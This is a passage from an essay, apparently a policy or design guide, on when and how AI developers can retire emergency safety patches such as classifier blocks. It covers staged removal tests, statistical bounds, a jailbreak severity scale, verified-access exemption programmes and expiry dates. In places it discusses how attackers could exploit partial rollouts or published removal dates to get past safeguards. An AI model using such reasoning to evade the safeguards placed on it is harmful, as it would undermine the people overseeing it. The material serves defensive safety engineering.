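| Retirement condition | With the block off, no harmful answer to 3,000 logged requests or to 300 newly written attempts to buy drugs |
| Log | Every blocked request, without the pupil's name, kept until the review |
| Notice | "We are blocking this word for now. Tap here if your question is harmless." |
| Appeal | A member of staff replies within one school day |

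Filling this in might take half an hour. The line for the lasting fix is probably the most useful, because it shows whether anyone is working on one. If that line is still empty in June, the patch has become the permanent solution, and the developer should judge it as one.

### Logs, notices and appeals

The developer has to keep the log until the review, which relies on it for evidence. A company that deletes its records after 30 days can't test a patch on three months of blocked requests. Blocked requests can be very private, though, and a developer with heavy traffic could keep a random sample instead of everything. Some business customers also have agreements that bar the developer from keeping any of their data, so the log may not cover their work.

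When a request triggers a classifier in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the answer, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one mistaken block can lower the quality of many later answers.

The notice may still puzzle the user. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so the cause may be text the user never typed. Naming the file responsible would save honest users time, but it would also show attackers what to change.

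As of September 2026, Anthropic charged users for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers blocked before the model had written anything. It charged for them to make coordinated attacks more expensive, and said these classifiers had its lowest false-positive rates. It did not charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage.

An appeal can get one person an answer and give the developer evidence about the patch. Anthropic's appeal routes seem better suited to gathering evidence. When it made Fable 5's hidden restriction visible, its developer account told users to run a feedback command in Claude Code, click thumbs-down in the chat apps or file a form for API requests. According to the post, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, these reports would help the company tune its classifiers. That helps later users more than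 the person who files the report. Security professionals whom Anthropic has approved for fewer restrictions have a separate form, and the company's safeguards team promises in a letter reproduced by Fintable (2026) that staff will review the specific block.

Appeals undercount mistakes because most people don't bother. If only one in 50 wrongly blocked users appeals, 40 successful appeals correspond to about 2,000 mistaken blocks. The owner should also read a random sample of blocked requests.

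### Testing removal in stages

The safest test is to replay logged requests through the current system with the patch turned off. Staff read the answers in private, so no user sees a harmful one.

A replay covers only what people typed while the patch was in force. Pupils who know that "weed" is blocked will write something else, so staff also need to write new attacks, starting with many rewordings of the request that caused the incident.

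The next stage is to run the patch silently. It still checks every request and records what it would have blocked, but it lets the request through. The owner can then compare each block it would have made with the answer the user received. This already carries the risks of removal, because users receive answers to requests that the patch would have blocked. A developer that has built a replacement can instead run the new filter silently while the old one keeps blocking, which adds no risk to users. Anthropic did this with its redesigned classifiers in December 2025.

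If a patch guards against something worse than an embarrassing answer, the developer can first lift it for a small share of accounts. Lifting it for a random 1% of requests instead would be a mistake, because someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who opened 100 accounts would have the same chance if the patch were off for 1% of all accounts, so the trial should exclude new accounts.

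Lifting a rarely triggered patch for a small share of accounts also provides little evidence about its effects. Suppose the homework chatbot receives a million requests a month and its block on the word "weed" stops 1,000 of them. Lifting the block for 1% of accounts would let through about ten of those, compared with about 300 in a 30% trial.

Software should be able to restore the patch without waiting for a meeting. One confirmed case of grave harm should be enough to trigger this, but the trigger for lesser harm has to allow for false alarms. If an automatic checker wrongly flags an average of two answers a day in the trial group, restoring the patch at the first flag would usually end the trial on its first day. A trigger of seven flags in a day would go off by chance about once in 220 days. If the average rose to six flags a day, the same trigger would go off on about two days in five,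 so the patch would typically be back within a few days.

### How many trials are enough

If the owner replays n requests and finds no harmful answers, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 requests with no harmful answers. If one harmful answer turns up, the bound rises to 4.7/n and the same claim takes about 470,000 requests. With two, it takes about 630,000.

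The choice of requests matters as much as the number. If ten in a million ordinary requests are harmful, a sample of 300,000 will contain about three. An unprotected chatbot that answered every harmful request would still have a 5% chance of passing the test, because the sample might not contain any.

Testing only the blocked requests is far more efficient than testing ordinary traffic, since removing the patch affects no other requests. The homework company might want removal to cause fewer than one harmful answer a month, or one per million requests. Showing this with ordinary traffic would take three million trials. But the block stops only 1,000 requests a month, so the owner just has to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those would get a harmful answer. That takes 3,000 logged requests, or three months' worth, which is why the first review on the card is set for June. At half a minute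 per answer, one person could read them all in 25 hours.

The rule assumes that the reader spots every harmful answer. If an automatic checker misses a fifth of them, the bound rises by a quarter, to 3.75/n, so the owner would need 3,750 requests. The rule also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but people who gave up may come back once they hear that the block is gone.

### When a single failure would be too many

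This method doesn't work when one failure could kill many people. No developer could run the billions of trials without a failure needed to rule out a very rare one, and a live trial that fails is the disaster the patch was meant to prevent. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 different attempts has nearly a 10% chance of success, and a skilled attacker will choose attempts that are likelier to work than random requests.

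The developer then needs evidence about what the model can do and what else would stop an attacker. Removing the patch could be justified if the model can't give meaningful help even with every safeguard off, or if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. If neither is true, as with Fable 5 and biological weapons, the developer can only replace the patch with something at least as strong and have skilled testers attack the replacement.

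Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a way to record the comparison with other tools. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0.

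The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

A developer could turn this into a retirement condition by rescoring the jailbreak at each review and removing the patch when the level reaches CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5's July patch might have met that condition before it went live. But the rescoring would have to cover everything a technique can unlock, not only the example in the first report.

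Using the scale this way has other problems. A jailbreak can become more dangerous with age, because its score for ease of discovery rises once someone publishes it. The scale also measures against whatever is widely available, so if one less careful company releases a model that writes a certain exploit, every other company has grounds to stop blocking it. None of the four scores counts the harmless work that a patch blocks, so the scale can show that a patch is no longer needed but not that it was too broad from the start.

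### Exempting people instead of lifting the patch

Developers can also keep a restriction for the public and lift it for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic and OpenAI now do this for cybersecurity. They mostly use it to relax planned safeguards, but it would also work for an emergency patch. The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and from OpenAI, whose programme is called Daybreak. Anthropic also has a higher tier for testing systems such as power grids and reviews every application for it with the US government.

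| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Newest models with fewer blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
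| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

An independent researcher can therefore get Anthropic's strongest public-facing cyber model with fewer blocks, but normally can't get GPT-6.2 Astra on the same terms. OpenAI also leaves its exemption off by default. In its coding app, an approved user has to turn it on before making a request, so the wider permission doesn't apply to work that doesn't need it.

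Applicants have to give up some privacy and convenience. Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and sometimes a live selfie, and it normally keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. Organisations that want Red Team Access need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of their testing work. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Its contract with organisations lets it suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. If an organisation breaks the terms and someone else suffers a loss, the organisation has to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on its liability.

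Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days in July 2026 and within seven by early October. Its current targets are two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand is causing longer waits. These are targets rather than measured times. Even two days is too slow for a company under attack, as Hugging Face was in July, so security teams have to apply before they need access.

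People who fail the checks may never learn why, because OpenAI says its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks. In a post on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reports being turned down after passing the identity check, although Anthropic had approved them immediately. Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, reports losing access in July 2026 over a lapsed plan and then being unable to get verified again. Two complaints don't show how common such problems are, but OpenAI has admitted to at least one wider error in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from the people affected, apologised and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

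Other applicants are unlikely to qualify, no matter how well they document their work. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers the laws of the place where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

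Access for biology is narrower. OpenAI requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an institution and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In August, Anthropic promised a trusted route for professional biologists, whom Fable 5's safeguards still shut out. Anthropic designed the safeguards on its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, to support life-science work as well as cybersecurity.

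Verified access can distinguish an incident responder from an attacker who asks for the same technical detail, which better classifiers can't do. The developer can also withdraw one person's access without restricting everyone else. But both companies acknowledge that approved users still have some requests blocked by mistake.

The programmes may also make the original restriction last longer. Security professionals are best able to explain why a cyber block is too broad, but they have less reason to complain once they have an exemption. The programmers and students who are still blocked may not know what they are missing. A developer also cannot treat a year without incidents among approved users as a successful trial of removing the block, because it chose those users for being unlikely to cause harm.

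### Dates that force a decision

Programmers already have a way to make temporary changes expire. A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release, and companies often use flags to try out features. Old flags pile up much as patches do. In *Feature Toggles* (2017), Pete Hodgson describes teams that give each flag an expiry date. Some add a "time bomb", which makes an automatic test fail, or even stops the program from starting, if the flag is still there after that date.

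Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires each entry in its menu of experimental settings to name its owners and the browser version in which it expires. Settings meant to stay go on a separate list, so keeping one permanently takes a deliberate step.

Leftover switches can also cause damage. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital reused an old flag for a new function, but one of its servers still had the old code. Turning on the flag restarted a discontinued trading program on that server, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A developer who retires a patch should therefore also delete its code and setting once the trial period is over.

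When a safety patch reaches its expiry date, it should stay active, and the next release should be blocked until staff have reviewed it. If the patch switched off automatically, the harm could return because someone forgot the date. Blocking the release puts pressure on staff to do the review, because they want to ship. Letting a trivial restriction lapse, such as a ban on mentioning goblins, would be fine.

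Legislators have tried expiry dates for much longer, with mixed results. Within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974, Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, whose powers were to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting them until a permanent law replaced them more than 25 years later. Bombings continued for much of that time, so although the renewals look like habit, they don't prove that nobody weighed the need. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 ended within two years.

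The United States has examples of both too. Congress let its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse after ten years. When 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Bing's emergency turn limit similarly came to look like part of the design.

US states have put expiry dates on whole government agencies. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the results, reports that 36 states adopted such laws between 1976 and 1981 and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Reviewing every agency took a lot of legislators' time. A developer that promised to review hundreds of blocklist entries every month could tire of it too, so harmless-looking entries should have longer review intervals or lapse by default.

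These well-known cases are not a representative sample, and we cannot know how long the same laws would have lasted without an expiry date. Still, they suggest that a date reliably forces a decision but has much less influence on what people decide. A retirement condition adds a test that people agree on before anyone has an interest in the result, which most of these laws lacked.

Publishing the date can help attackers. If a company announces that it will stop blocking an exploit technique on 1 March, an attacker can prepare and return on 2 March. Anthropic had a similar worry about making Fable 5's hidden restriction visible. A published date probably helps attackers less than visibility does, since anyone can easily check whether a block has been lifted by retrying the request every week. The date matters most for attacks that take a long time to prepare.

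The company can avoid most of the problem by announcing a review instead of a removal. It could promise to review every emergency patch within three months, publish each decision afterwards, and have an outside auditor check that the reviews happen. An attacker would then learn when staff will review the patch but not whether they will remove it.

A badly chosen condition for removing a patch is easier for attackers to manipulate. If a company says it will remove a patch after 90 days without an attempted attack, attackers only have to stay quiet for 90 days. Staying quiet doesn't help them if removal depends on how the model responds when the company's own staff attack it.
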